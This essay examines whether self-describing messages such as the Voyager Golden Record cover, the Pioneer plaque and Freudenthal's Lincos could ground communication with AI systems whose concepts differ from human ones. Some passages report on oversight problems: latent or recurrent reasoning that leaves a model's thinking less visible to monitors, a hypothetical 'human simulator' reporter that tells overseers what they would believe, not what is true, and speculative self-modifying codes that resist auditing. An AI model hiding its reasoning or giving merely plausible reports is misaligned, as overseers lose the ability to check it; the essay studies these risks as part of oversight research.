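# Self-describing messages built from mathematics and physical constants, and whether they could ground communication with AI systems whose concepts are unknown

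## The problem of talking with a system whose concepts are unknown

A self-describing message contains the instructions for reading it. The sender assumes that the receiver shares no language or code with them but knows a few things, such as how to count or how a hydrogen atom behaves, and defines everything else from those. So far people have designed such messages mainly for extraterrestrials. The Golden Record aboard the two Voyager probes has one on its cover, and the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published a whole self-describing language, Lincos, in 1960.

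AI systems now do work that the people responsible for them cannot follow step by step, and these systems may not use the same concepts as people. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that the intelligence produced by scaling up deep learning is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this line with approval in *An Alien Mind*. If Pachocki is right, an overseer (a person or institution responsible for understanding and checking an AI system) is somewhat like an astronomer who has received a signal from an unknown sender. The question is whether mathematics and physical constants could give the overseer and the system a starting point for communication.

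### How a message can explain itself

Here is a very short self-describing message.

```
••   ▲   ••
•••   ▲   •••
••  ▼  •••   ▲   •••••
```

Suppose the receiver can count and see that the dots come in groups. On the first two lines, ▲ stands between things that are alike, so it might mean "looks the same as". The third line rules out that reading because its two sides look different. Both sides still total five dots if ▼ means "plus", so the line narrows ▲ to "equals" and also introduces addition. From there the sender can go on to multiplication, unknowns and eventually physical quantities. The opening part of such a message, from which the receiver learns the symbols, is called the primer.

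All three lines fit if ▲ means "is no greater than" as well as if it means "equals". Adding more true equations would not rule out the first reading, since a number is never greater than one it equals. The sender can address this by using another sign, say ◄, in lines such as •• ◄ •••, and never using ▲ there. But then the receiver has to notice that ▲ is missing and assume that the sender left it out on purpose. People make that kind of assumption without thinking, and much of the disagreement over self-describing messages is about whether other receivers would.

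A primer also works only if ▲ means the same at the end of the message as it did at the beginning. *What extraterrestrial and AI communication could share in common*, a University of Oxford article by a doctoral student, questions this assumption. It describes "self-modifying communication", in which the messages themselves change the rules of interpretation. In its made-up example, the doubled word in "I like like" prompts the listener to predict what the speaker would say next. The listener fills that in and updates a model that both parties maintain, so the next repetition decodes differently. An outsider might hear only noise. The student worries that AI systems with lasting memory and long histories with their users could in theory drift towards something similar, which would make them hard to audit. The article offers no evidence that any system does so, and the student concedes that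 such a code is fragile, because one error corrupts everything the receiver decodes afterwards. Simulated agents also tend to settle on stable conventions. For now, it seems reasonable to assume a fixed code.

### What it means for concepts to be unknown

An ontology here is the set of things and categories that a mind or model uses to represent the world. Two very different ontologies can cover the same facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an imaginary vault guarded by an AI system. The human owner thinks of the diamond in the vault as being "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The AI system may have no entry for the diamond's location, and may instead have an entry for every point in space, with coordinates (x, y, z), that records what is there. Translating is easy in this case, because one can search the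 points for the diamond and check which of the owner's categories its location falls under.

The example is easy because it comes with labels. Nearly all current AI programs are neural networks, and their activations have no labels. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one point inside itself while processing an input. Researchers can read every one of these numbers, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that nobody regards having them as enough to understand the network.

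Understanding a symbol also requires grounding, which is whatever ties the symbol to the thing it stands for, beyond its relations to other symbols. Someone who finds a dictionary of an unknown language, written entirely in that language, can work out how the words relate to each other and still not know which one means "water". The word "hydrogen" needs a lot of grounding, while the dots above need almost none because two dots are already an instance of two.

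The everyday way to ground a word is ostension, which means pointing to an example that both parties can observe, as when a parent points at a dog and says "dog". Nobody can do this for a receiver light years away, so the designers of interstellar messages use hydrogen, which the receiver can presumably observe for itself. An overseer is in a much better position with an AI system, because both can have the same photograph or chess position in front of them, and the overseer can watch the system's activations change. Any argument about extraterrestrials has to account for this difference before it is applied to AI.

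### Three kinds of system

Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, each containing some concepts that the other lacks. They expect that even the shared concepts would turn out to differ on close inspection. They take this as a premise without trying to prove it, and how much it matters depends on the kind of system.

A language model that learned from human text needs no primer to take in an English sentence, but it may not connect the words to the same concepts that people do. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose value tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think this label misleads people into believing they have found the human concept, when the unit probably departs from it in systematic ways that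 no one has worked out. They also point to cases in which adding one meaningless word to a prompt drastically changes a model's response. People have no idea how to reason about this effect, which suggests that the model distinguishes between inputs in ways that people do not.

Some AI models learned from no language at all, including chess engines and models that predict physical systems or the shapes of proteins. They have no words, so an overseer cannot ask them questions. People do share the models' inputs and outputs, such as the board and the legal moves, or the atoms and their positions. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo startled experts with its 37th move and went on to win. Everyone could see the move, but according to Hewitt and colleagues, humans have yet to understand the general idea behind it.

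Humans may still be able to learn a concept they lack. Hewitt and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Schut and others on AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The experimenters extracted concepts from the program that went beyond known human play and taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title. They chose these players as the people most likely to grasp the ideas, so the experiment is weak evidence about what an ordinary overseer could learn from a system that works on something less well defined than chess.

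A future system might reason in vectors instead of words. A vector is a list of numbers, like an activation. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that today's models can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one step of computation, so they write down an intermediate result, read it back in and continue. These notes, called the chain of thought, are an incomplete record of the model's reasoning, but people can read them, and OpenAI has caught misbehaviour during training by doing so.

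Latent reasoning models do not write out their intermediate steps as text. At the end of each step, a model has an activation, *h*. An ordinary model uses *h* to pick a word and feeds that word into the next step. A latent reasoner feeds in *h* itself, or a projection of it, and returns to text only to produce the answer (*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, 2026). Picking a word discards most of what was in *h*, so keeping the whole vector may let the model carry several unfinished lines of reasoning at once. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, treats one method, COCONUT, as having demonstrated this, while *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* calls it a hypothesis. If models do reason this way, an intermediate step may not correspond to any sentence, even in principle.

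*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) presents prototype agents that think in vectors and switch to text when they need to use a tool, and it describes their latent thoughts as directly inspectable. How far commercial models have moved in this direction is disputed. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model would leave less of its thinking visible. Hashim identifies the technique as "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything down. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could not do much in a single step, so this would mean that Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, though, and told reporters that models'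 thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor, according to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. Mills reports that OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that nobody intended this.

### Reference, query and true answer

"Communicating" with a system can mean at least three different things, and an overseer can succeed at one without succeeding at the others.

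The most basic problem is reference, which means getting the overseer and the system to pick out the same thing. In the vault example, the overseer has to find whatever inside the AI system corresponds to the diamond. The second problem is asking the system a question, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and understanding the answer. The third is knowing that the answer is true.

Researchers can locate a concept inside a system without being able to ask the system about it. Before the AlphaZero experiment, they had already found activations in chess engines that correlate with human concepts such as king safety. Those activations roughly locate the concept, but finding them does not enable the engine to take questions about king safety.

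A person and a language model can also exchange questions and answers smoothly while using the same term for different things, and this may be the more common problem with language models. Hewitt and colleagues give "high-quality code" as a notion that differs between people and machines. An overseer who asks a model whether some code is high quality will get an intelligible yes or no, but the answer may be about a slightly different property.

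The vault story is about the gap between an intelligible answer and a true one. Its AI system contains a predictor that forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. In some sequences, a robber tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone. A predictor that forecasts this picture correctly, and for the right reasons, must reflect the tampering somewhere in its internal computation, which gives people something to ask about. Christiano and colleagues imagine attaching a second component, the reporter, that draws on that computation to answer questions in plain English. Its developers would train it on simple cases in which people already know the right answer.

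Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed into human terms, while the "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. They agree on the simple cases. But if a thief has taken the diamond and the camera still shows it, the direct translator says that the diamond is gone and the human simulator says that it is there. The two answers are equally easy to understand. This thought experiment concerns what training could produce and is not evidence of what it does produce. It shows that answers can be clear, and correct in every case that people can check, without being honest.

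Self-describing messages mostly address the problem of reference, and to some extent that of queries. On their own, they probably cannot ensure that what is said is true, because a being who had learned Lincos perfectly could still lie in it.

### Where the disagreements lie

Four views compete over how to communicate across a gap between ontologies.

1. Any technically capable receiver must know the same mathematics and physics as the sender, so a message that starts there can go on to define the rest.
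2. A description alone, however long, cannot fix what its words refer to, because other things could always fit the same description.
3. Understanding comes from exchange, when two parties pursue goals and can each check whether they are making progress.
4. AI systems already use human words, and what remains is to add words for the concepts that one side lacks, which is what Hewitt and colleagues propose.

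They part on five questions.

1. Do readers who have not seen a self-describing message before manage to decode it?
2. Do AI systems arrive at the same mathematics and physics as people, or at something else that happens to give the same predictions?
3. Can known quantities serve as anchors inside a neural network? An anchor is an item known to be represented on both sides, which researchers can use to line up the rest.
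4. Can definitions that start in physics ever reach the concepts that overseers ask about, such as harm or deception?
5. Can anyone check a translation of an AI system's internal states when no person knows the right answer independently?

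## The first view: how the Golden Record defines its units from the hydrogen atom

In March 1972 the probe Pioneer 10 left Earth with a small engraved plaque on its antenna supports, and Pioneer 11 carried an identical plaque a year later. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Frank Drake had settled most of the contents in a few hours. In 1977 they included much more on the Voyager probes' Golden Record, a gold-plated copper disc that carries music, greetings in 55 languages and 115 pictures. Both messages rest on the idea that physics can give sender and receiver their first shared vocabulary.

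The argument starts from the claim that anyone able to recover such a probe must know a good deal of physics. Sagan wrote in *The Cosmic Connection* (1973) that Pioneer 10 would need about 80,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star, and that it would not enter another planetary system in the next 10 billion years. A finder would therefore have to spot a small, silent object between the stars, fly out to it and pick it up, which takes advanced engineering. Because physics is the same throughout the galaxy, Sagan thought that science was "the only language we share with the recipients".

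Sagan gave a second reason in *Murmurs of Earth*, the 1978 book about the record. He argued that all intelligent species, however different their starting points, have to deal with the same laws of nature, so what they know should gradually converge. He added that "perhaps it is only a hope". The Marginalian's *We Are Singing Stardust* (2014) reprints the passage. In the same chapter, which appeared in Catalan as *Missatge per als temps* (1981), Sagan predicted that the first successful exchanges would be about science, even if both sides would rather discuss music or social customs. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky later made a similar argument about arithmetic.

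The first reason seems stronger to me than the second would be alone, but it establishes only that the finder is competent, not that the finder divides the world into protons and electrons. That reason also depends on how the receiver got the message. A chess engine did not have to cross interstellar space to get its input, and nothing in its training involved hydrogen.

### The drawing that fixes the unit

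NASA's *The Golden Record Cover* places the drawing of the hydrogen atom at the lower right of the cover, a map of pulsars at the lower left, the record and its stylus at the upper left, and the instructions for rebuilding the pictures at the upper right. The caption in Sagan's Catalan chapter gives the same layout. Popular accounts often differ. Jalopnik's *Here's What's On The Golden Record* puts the hydrogen atom, its suggested starting point, at the bottom left, and Science Focus' *NASA's interstellar mixtape* shows it at the top left. A NASA photo caption, *Instructions for Aliens*, places the record and stylus at the bottom right, which would be correct if the cover were upside down. A finder would also have trouble orienting the cover, because it is round, and would see no mark singling out the hydrogen drawing as the place to begin.

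That drawing consists of two circles, a line connecting them and the digit 1. Each circle stands for a hydrogen atom, which has one proton and one electron. Both particles have a property called spin, which makes them behave like tiny magnets. The atom has slightly more energy when the two spins point the same way than when they point in opposite directions. Physicists call the change between these two states, the lowest that hydrogen has, the hyperfine transition. When an atom drops from the higher state to the lower one, it gives off a radio wave with a frequency of 1420.4058 megahertz. The period and the wavelength follow from that:

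```
period     = 1 / frequency
           = 1 / (1,420,405,800 per second)
           ≈ 0.704 billionths of a second

wavelength = speed of light / frequency
           = 299,792,458 / 1,420,405,800 metres
           ≈ 21.1 centimetres
```

On the Voyager cover, the digit 1 stands for the period of a radio wave that hydrogen emits. Hydrogen is a sensible choice because it is the most common element in the universe, and radio astronomers detect this wave wherever hydrogen gas collects. Sagan expected an advanced civilization to have "no difficulty" with the drawing.

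The 0.70 nanoseconds is the time between one crest of the radio wave and the next, but some people have mistaken it for the time that the electron's spin takes to change. PBS, Jalopnik and Lewin's *Dear E.T.* (2017) all make this mistake, as does a scientist in Smithsonian Magazine's *Carl Sagan and "The Sounds of Earth"*. An undisturbed atom stays in the higher state for about 11 million years on average before it drops to the lower one. Brutus Journal (2022) puts this wait at 10 million years.

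The mistake is easy to make because the drawing shows two states joined by a line, and both quantities are times related to the change between them. NASA's own explanation refers to the time interval "associated with the transition", which fits either. The popular accounts still give the right number, but only because NASA had published it. A finder who made the same mistake would not have that published number and would start from a unit about 500 billion trillion times too long.

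### Playing the record and rebuilding the pictures

The finder can recover from this by trying the unit out. Around the drawing of the record runs a binary number in which a vertical stroke means 1 and a horizontal stroke means 0, so that five is | – |. It gives the time for one turn of the record, 3.6 seconds, which is half the speed of an ordinary long-playing record. NASA describes two more times on the cover, one for a whole side and one for a single line of a picture. In hydrogen periods they come to:

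| What the number measures | Ordinary units | Hydrogen periods | Binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn of the record | 3.6 seconds | 5.11 billion | 33 |
| One side of the record | about an hour | about 5.1 trillion | 43 |
| One line of a picture | about 8 milliseconds | about 11 million | 24 |

Of the three possible units, only the period gives a plausible speed for the record. If the finder took the unit to be the 11-million-year wait, one turn of the record would last about 56 quadrillion years, some four million times the present age of the universe. If the finder took it to be the wavelength, the number beside the record would be a length of about a million kilometres, but the record is 30 centimetres across.

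This works because the finder has the record itself, which helps rule out wrong readings of its cover. A radio message, such as the one astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope in 1974, arrives without any object to check it against. In this respect, an overseer is more like the finder of a probe, because the overseer can share an AI system's inputs.

NASA supplied a stylus but no turntable, so the finder has to build one. The drawing shows the stylus at the outer edge, where the recording begins, and a second drawing below it shows the record from the side.

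The team turned each photograph into a video signal, like those used in television at the time, and recorded it in the groove as sound. The drawings at the upper right show how to reverse this. The top drawing shows the signal at the start of a picture, with the first three lines numbered in binary and the duration of a line marked. The next shows that the lines run vertically, side by side, with a slight stagger. The one below it shows a complete frame of 512 lines. At 8 milliseconds a line, a picture takes about four seconds to play, or a little more than one turn of the record.

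A finder could still use these instructions without understanding the hydrogen drawing at all. The time for a turn and the time for a line are in the same unit, so dividing one by the other gives about 450 lines per turn whatever the unit is. The finder could check this by counting how often the signal repeats in one turn of the groove. Even if the record were played at the wrong speed, the pictures would come out right as long as the finder cut the signal into lines at the right places. The finder needs hydrogen mostly for the music and the voices, which the wrong speed would distort.

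The last drawing in the column is a circle, and the first picture on the record is the same circle. If the finder spaces the picture's lines too closely, the circle comes out tall and thin, and if they are too far apart it comes out wide. The finder can adjust the spacing until the circle is round, without outside help. I think this is the cleverest thing on the cover, although some mistakes would go unnoticed. A circle looks the same in a mirror, so a finder who laid the lines from right to left would see a correct circle, but every later picture would be reversed. The circle also helps only someone who has already guessed that part of the recording is pictures. The writer in Science Focus imagines an alien who is listening to the music when several minutes of rasping noise begin, and who doesn't suspect that the noise encodes a picture.

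### Where and when the probe set out

The map at the lower left shows the Sun's position relative to 14 pulsars. A pulsar is a collapsed star that spins rapidly and sends out radio pulses at very regular intervals. A line runs from the Sun towards each pulsar, with the pulsar's period written beside it in binary. A fifteenth line has no number and points towards the centre of the galaxy.

Drake and Sagan had already used this map on the Pioneer plaque, and Exploring Binary's *Binary Code on the Pioneer 10 Spacecraft* works out all 14 numbers. The smallest is 47,057,538. Multiplying it by 0.704 nanoseconds gives 0.0331 seconds, the period of the pulsar in the Crab Nebula. The largest, 5,320,116,676, gives 3.75 seconds.

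On the plaque, the hydrogen drawing stands for a length as well as a time, so the finder must work out which one these numbers use. Sagan reasoned that as lengths they would come to a few dozen times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Distances on that scale within the solar system change constantly, and nobody would bother to send them. The decoded numbers give lengths of between about 10,000 kilometres and three times the distance to the Moon, so Sagan's figure seems too high, but his argument still holds. A 1973 article on the plaque, which Exploring Binary's author quotes in a comment, adds that the number of digits is a clue. Its writers could think of no quantity other than a time that people might know to ten significant figures.

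The same article explains how to tell which end of a number to start from. A binary number always begins with a 1, so if there is a horizontal stroke (0) at one end, the number must start at the other. This settles the direction of the eight numbers, out of 14, that end in 0. A finder would have to assume that the other six run the same way.

Pulsars slow down over time, so the map also shows when it was made. The Crab pulsar's period grows by about 13 microseconds a year, or nearly 19,000 hydrogen periods, so the period on the map is more than precise enough to identify a year. The finder compares it with the pulsar's current period and works backwards, which requires knowing how the rate of slowing has changed since. Sagan thought that the 14 periods and directions would narrow the origin to a single year and a region containing perhaps a thousand stars. The plaque has a row of planets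 along the bottom to identify the Sun among them. The Voyager cover omits this row, so the finder has to learn about the planets from the pictures on the record.

The cover also carries a patch of very pure uranium-238, two centimetres across. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.51 billion years, meaning that half of any sample decays into other elements, its daughters, in that time. If *D* is the number of daughter atoms at the end of the decay chain and *U* the number of uranium atoms left, the age of the patch is:

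```
age = 4.51 billion years × log₂(1 + D/U)
```

After a billion years, about 86% of the uranium remains and 14% has decayed, which makes the ratio *D/U* about 0.17. The clock is much harder to read early on. After 80,000 years, only about 12 atoms in every million have decayed, so the purity matters because any daughter atoms present in the patch from the start would make it look older than it is.

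The uranium clock does not depend on the hydrogen unit, because the finder can measure the half-life in any unit. The uranium itself is there, so the finder has no drawing of it to interpret, but they must realise that somebody put it there to serve as a clock. NASA describes it as a check on the date from the pulsar map. According to Lewin, the second picture on the record provides another check on the date. It shows the Andromeda galaxy, whose position relative to its small companion galaxies changes slowly enough to remain useful when the other clues are no longer usable.

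### Numbers and units inside the record

The cover gives the finder a single unit of time. Two pictures by Drake near the start of the sequence define the rest of the system of measurement.

One picture introduces numbers. As Lewin describes it, a group of dots stands next to the same number in binary and then in decimal digits, and the list goes up to 1,000. The picture then shows addition, multiplication and fractions. Drake wanted to put measurements on the photographs, and binary becomes unwieldy for large numbers, though it would have been enough for a purely mathematical message.

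The other picture, which NASA calls *Physical unit definitions*, again starts from the hydrogen atom. Its three basic units are the atom's mass and the period and wavelength of the atom's radio wave. It uses the mass to define grams, kilograms and the mass of the Earth, the period to define seconds, days and years, and the wavelength to define units from the ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, to the kilometre. A second is about 1.42 billion periods, a metre about 4.74 wavelengths, and a gram about 6 × 10²³ hydrogen atoms. The hydrogen drawing now stands for three different quantities, so the symbols next to it have to show which one is meant.

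Drake and his colleagues used these units in the next pictures to give the diameters and masses of the Sun and planets, and the planets' distances from the Sun. Later pictures cover the chemical elements, DNA and human life, with sizes and durations marked on many of the photographs. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, told Lewin that without a scale, a viewer couldn't tell whether the Earth in a photograph would fit in a bread box or was 100,000 miles across. Jon Lomberg, the record's design director, wanted the measurements to show time as well, such as how long it takes for a baby to form or a gymnast to complete a routine on the balance beam.

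Each step relies on the ones before it, so a finder who misread the decimal digits would get every later measurement wrong. The planets are a good place to catch such a mistake, because anyone who understands gravity can check whether the sizes and masses are plausible.

### What the finder has to know besides physics

The Pioneer plaque also included a way to check its unit of length, but people still disagree about what it measures. The binary number 8 appears between two marks near the right-hand edge, beside the drawings of a man and a woman, and stands for eight wavelengths, or 169 centimetres. Sagan, one of the plaque's designers, wrote that this is the height of the spacecraft, whose outline is behind the two figures, and that the finder could confirm the unit by measuring the spacecraft itself. Exploring Binary and *The Pioneer Plaque* (2019), a post on a blog about drawing, take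 it to be the height of the woman. The woman's height seems more likely, since the spacecraft's dish antenna alone was 2.74 metres across. In that case, the finder could still check the unit by measuring the spacecraft and comparing its outline with hers.

The plaque gives the planets' distances from the Sun in another unit, one tenth of Mercury's distance. Mercury is at 10, the Earth at 26 and Pluto at 1,020. To signal the change of unit, the designers gave the 1s in these numbers small feet, like the serifs on a printed letter. A finder seems unlikely to work that out, and one who missed it would at first put Mercury about two metres from the Sun. The mistake would do little harm, because the proportions between the planets' distances are the same in any unit.

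The Voyager team kept the hydrogen drawing and the pulsar map from the Pioneer plaque and dropped the rest from the cover, but the new drawings also depend on conventions. A finder has to see that a line can represent the edge of a solid object, and that the views of the record from above and from the side show the same object. *The Pioneer Plaque* points out that people learn such conventions at school, along with the habit of drawing an electron as a dot when physicists describe it as more like a cloud. The laws of physics don't determine any of these choices. The finder also has to work out that the drawings at the upper right form a sequence running from top to bottom.

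Lomberg replies that critics give up too soon. They look at the cover for a couple of minutes, fail to understand it and conclude that extraterrestrials would fail too. He argues that anyone who found a real alien artefact would spend far longer on it and bring in experts from many fields. His point about effort is fair, and it can be tested with human readers. Lomberg also told Lewin that the whole record took six weeks, and that the team settled in an afternoon questions that a panel could have discussed for a month. The Pioneer plaque took three weeks. Some of the awkward choices may therefore reflect haste more than any limit of the method.

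The art historian Ernst Gombrich criticised the plaque in *Scientific American* in 1972, asking how beings without our kind of sight could see it. Sagan gave two answers in *The Cosmic Connection*. The first was that eyes that work with visible light should be common on other planets, because planetary atmospheres block most kinds of radiation but let through visible light and radio waves, and radio waves are too long for an eye of any reasonable size. The second was that beings who could catch a probe between the stars could presumably build an instrument to scan it. The second answer is better because it holds however the finder's senses evolved, and it applies equally to the Voyager cover.

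Gombrich also objected to the arrow on the line that marks the probe's path. An arrow suggests a direction to people because their ancestors shot arrows, and a species that had never hunted might not understand it. Sagan replied that the finder could work out the arrow's meaning without knowing about arrows, because the line runs from the third planet to a small picture of the spacecraft, which the finder would have. The finder might even infer that the spacecraft's makers descended from hunters.

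This is an odd defence of the arrow, since it amounts to showing that the plaque would work without one. It also relies on the finder recognising the small picture as an outline of the probe from one particular side. Sagan conceded elsewhere in the book that other civilizations might not share our conventions of perspective and line drawing, and for that reason he considered the human figures the most mysterious part of the plaque. The picture of the probe depends on the same conventions, although the finder can at least compare it with the probe itself.

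## The first view: Lincos and later languages that teach themselves

Hans Freudenthal's language Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, consists entirely of radio signals of different lengths and wavelengths, so its receiver doesn't have to interpret pictures. Freudenthal's 224-page *Lincos* (1960) sets out the language, which he intended to carry "the whole bulk of our knowledge". Its four chapters cover mathematics, time, behaviour, and finally space, motion and mass. He planned a second volume on matter, the Earth, life and more of human behaviour, but it never appeared, according to Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part I*.

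### Numbers and logic

Freudenthal (1980), in *Towards a Cosmic Language*, explains how a message that begins with sums can be misread. A broadcast might consist of four pulses, an unknown word POF, two pulses, another unknown word RIK, and six pulses, then two pulses, POF, one pulse, RIK, and three pulses. POF looks like "plus" and RIK like "equals", but POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", so that the first line reads "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". More sums would not expose the mistake, because *a* + *b* = *c* is true exactly when *a* = *c* − *b*. Freudenthal's remedy was to start with sentences that contain only one unknown word.

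The book therefore opens with comparisons. Bassi (1992), in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, reproduces lines like these:

```
• • • • •   >   • • •
• • •       <   • • • • •
• • • •     =   • • • •
```

Freudenthal used familiar symbols on paper, but each stands for an arbitrary radio signal that the receiver has never heard. The sender repeats each kind of line with many different numbers before going on to the next. Separate words for "greater than" and "less than" make the receiver less likely to take = to mean "is no greater than", but they don't rule it out.

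Plus and minus come next, and then binary numerals replace the pulses. Freudenthal introduces variables by substitution. In Bassi's example, the sender starts with 4 + 3 > 2 + 3 and repeats the line with other numbers in place of the 3s. The last line has the new sign *a* in both places, so the receiver should gather that *a* can stand for any number. To teach "implies", the sender puts the new word between pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first. Repeating fractions such as 0.333… introduce "and so on", which Freudenthal considered the key to all mathematics. The sender can also ask questions, for example by writing ?x x + 2 = 7 to ask for the *x* that makes the equation true.

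Freudenthal called this method "quasi-general definition". He gives some examples and trusts the receiver to generalise. Latronico (2008), in *Communication Against Logical Form*, objects that examples of = with the numbers one to five do not strictly imply anything about six. The receiver can extend the pattern to six only by considering what the sender meant.

A few counterexamples help, but Freudenthal couldn't always find one. When he introduced the word for "set", he had already treated numbers as sets, as mathematicians do, so he had no suitable example of something that was not a set. He therefore stated that the logical sign for "and" is not a set. A receiver who already had the idea of a set might understand this, but anyone else could reasonably suspect a transmission error.

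### Signals that last as long as what they name

Pulses teach numbers by ostension, as dots do on paper. Freudenthal found one other thing that a radio signal can exemplify, which is duration:

```
Dur ———  =  Sec 3
```

Dur means "duration", the dash is a continuous signal, = means "equals" as before, Sec is the word for a second, and 3 is the number of seconds the dash lasts. Because this line contains two unknown words, Freudenthal has the sender repeat it with dashes of different lengths until the receiver notices that the number is always proportional to the length. The sender also changes the wavelength, because on a single wavelength the number would also be proportional to the count of wave crests in the dash, and the receiver might take Sec to mean some quantity of crests.

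A receiver of Lincos can learn the unit of time by timing the dash, whereas the finder of a Voyager probe has to work it out from a drawing. If the two planets are moving towards or away from each other, the measurement will be slightly off, by about one part in 10,000 at 30 kilometres a second.

From then on, a clock ticks on its own wavelength, so every moment in the broadcast has a number. The sender transmits a noise, then a sentence containing the clock times when the noise began and ended, the new word Fit, and a copy of the noise. After enough of these examples, the receiver should realise that Fit means "happened".

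Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* argues that Freudenthal had a philosophical reason for building on number and duration. His mentor, the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, held that the mind constructs the natural numbers from its experience of time passing. If Freudenthal took the idea from Brouwer, Lincos depends on a shared inner experience, whereas Sagan's argument for the Golden Record depended on shared science.

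### Teaching words through staged conversations

Freudenthal called the chapter on behaviour the most substantial and the most difficult. At this stage the receiver has no words for bodies or movement, so the characters in it can't do anything except talk, and the only subject they can talk about is mathematics. A typical scene begins like this:

```
Ha Inq Hb   ?x 4x = 10
```

Ha and Hb are two characters, and Inq means "says to". Ha uses the sign ?x to ask Hb for a value of *x* that satisfies 4x = 10. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha says Mal. Hb tries 1/4, and Ha says Mal again. When Hb answers 5/2, Ha says Ben. Ben followed correct answers in earlier scenes, so the receiver can guess that it expresses approval and that Mal expresses disapproval.

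As Bassi notes, the first answer in this scene, 10/4, was true. Ha disapproves of it because Hb has not reduced the fraction to its lowest terms. Lincos has other words for "true" and "false". In another scene, Ha asks how much 100 + 1 is, and Hb replies "100 + 1". Ha objects that what Hb said is true but that saying it was bad.

In later scenes, characters also receive a Mal for answering obscurely or for speaking when nobody asked them. Latronico asks what a false statement, a useless truth, an obscure answer and an interruption have in common. They all break rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described some years after Lincos appeared, under which people expect each other to be truthful, informative, clear and relevant. A receiver whose own conversations follow similar rules could spot the pattern, but any other receiver would see a list of unrelated incidents. The scenes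 also teach little about what "good" means, since Ha has approved only of good answers.

Lincos teaches its word for "know" through scenes in which one character tells another the answer to a question, and the second character then "knows" it. Up to this point, "knows" could just as well mean "has been told". But in the scene that introduces "perceive", a character knows something without being told. A noise occurs, Ha asks Hb what happened, and Hb reproduces the noise. Ha asks whether anyone had told Hb about it, and Hb says no. When Ha asks why Hb knows, Hb says, "I perceived it."

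According to Latronico, a computer that took "know" to mean "has been told" would have to treat Hb's claim as false, and might conclude that "perceive" means "say something false". To avoid this, the receiver has to reason about the sender. Lincos already has a word for "false", and the sender has avoided unnecessary words so far, so the new word probably means something new. The sender also knows the language better than the receiver. The receiver should therefore conclude that its understanding of "know" was too narrow, and revise it.

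Freudenthal teaches wanting by having a character refuse to answer a question with "I don't want to". Other characters say "I want to" to announce what they are about to do. Two characters promise each other something, and a third says that they are now obliged to do it. Someone urges a liar to tell the truth. A new character, Ba, can observe events and make unintelligible sounds but cannot speak or count, and the others say that Ba is an animal.

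The chapter ends with games. In one, two players take turns choosing a number from one to ten, and whoever takes the running total past a hundred wins a forfeit from the loser. In a game for three, two players form an alliance, and the third tries to break it by offering one of them a better deal. By this time the characters can hold fairly subtle conversations. Ha asks Ho to forget a remark that Ho has overheard, and Ho promises to try but points out that wanting to forget something makes it harder to forget.

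Freudenthal estimated that teaching about two hundred words this way, not counting those of mathematics and logic, takes several hundred pages. He called the vocabulary tentative and expected critics to find inconsistencies in it.

### Space, motion and mass

Physics comes last in Lincos. If Ha and Hb perceive the same event at different times, they must be in different places, and Freudenthal defines the distance between them as proportional to the time a message takes to get from one to the other. Once the sender states the speed of light, a receiver who knows the length of a second can work out the unit of length. Lincos then gives that unit much more precisely with a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, whereas the Voyager cover starts with hydrogen.

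The receiver can also use the hydrogen formula to correct the error that the planets' motion caused in its measurement of the second. The formula gives the unit of length independently of the dashes, and dividing that length by the stated speed of light gives a time. If this time differs from the one the receiver measured from the dashes, the difference shows how fast the two planets are approaching or separating.

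For mass, the characters first remark that one of two things of equal size is harder to carry. The sender then describes collisions and states Newton's law of gravitation. If *g* is the number that the sender gives for the strength of gravity, and *G* is its strength as the receiver has measured it, then:

```
unit of mass = g × (unit of length)³ / (G × (unit of time)²)
```

The receiver knows everything on the right-hand side. The sender can use these units to describe the planets by their masses and orbits and say which one people live on.

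### What Lincos takes for granted

Freudenthal assumed that the receivers would be "akin to humanity in their mental facilities and development", though not necessarily in their bodies. This is a much bigger assumption than the one behind the Golden Record, which was that the finder knows physics. According to Bassi, the receivers must, among other things, share our intuitions about counting, take a longer pause as a stronger break, and have a language of their own in which context and implication work much as they do in ours.

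Latronico concludes that Lincos is "a mere vocabulary" because it names concepts that the receiver must already have, rather than teaching them. Shells and Pebbles makes the same point more kindly, saying that Freudenthal's extraterrestrial pupils know the mathematics but not the teacher's language, the reverse of schoolchildren. Assuming that the receiver already has the concept is fine for numbers, because anyone who has built a radio telescope can count, but it is much less safe for "want" and "polite".

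Freudenthal's condition is a problem for anyone hoping to use Lincos with AI systems, because the systems that come closest to meeting it need Lincos least. A language model has learned from an enormous number of conversations, but it can also read English. A chess engine has never taken part in a conversation, so nothing would lead it to interpret the exchanges between Ha and Hb as one.

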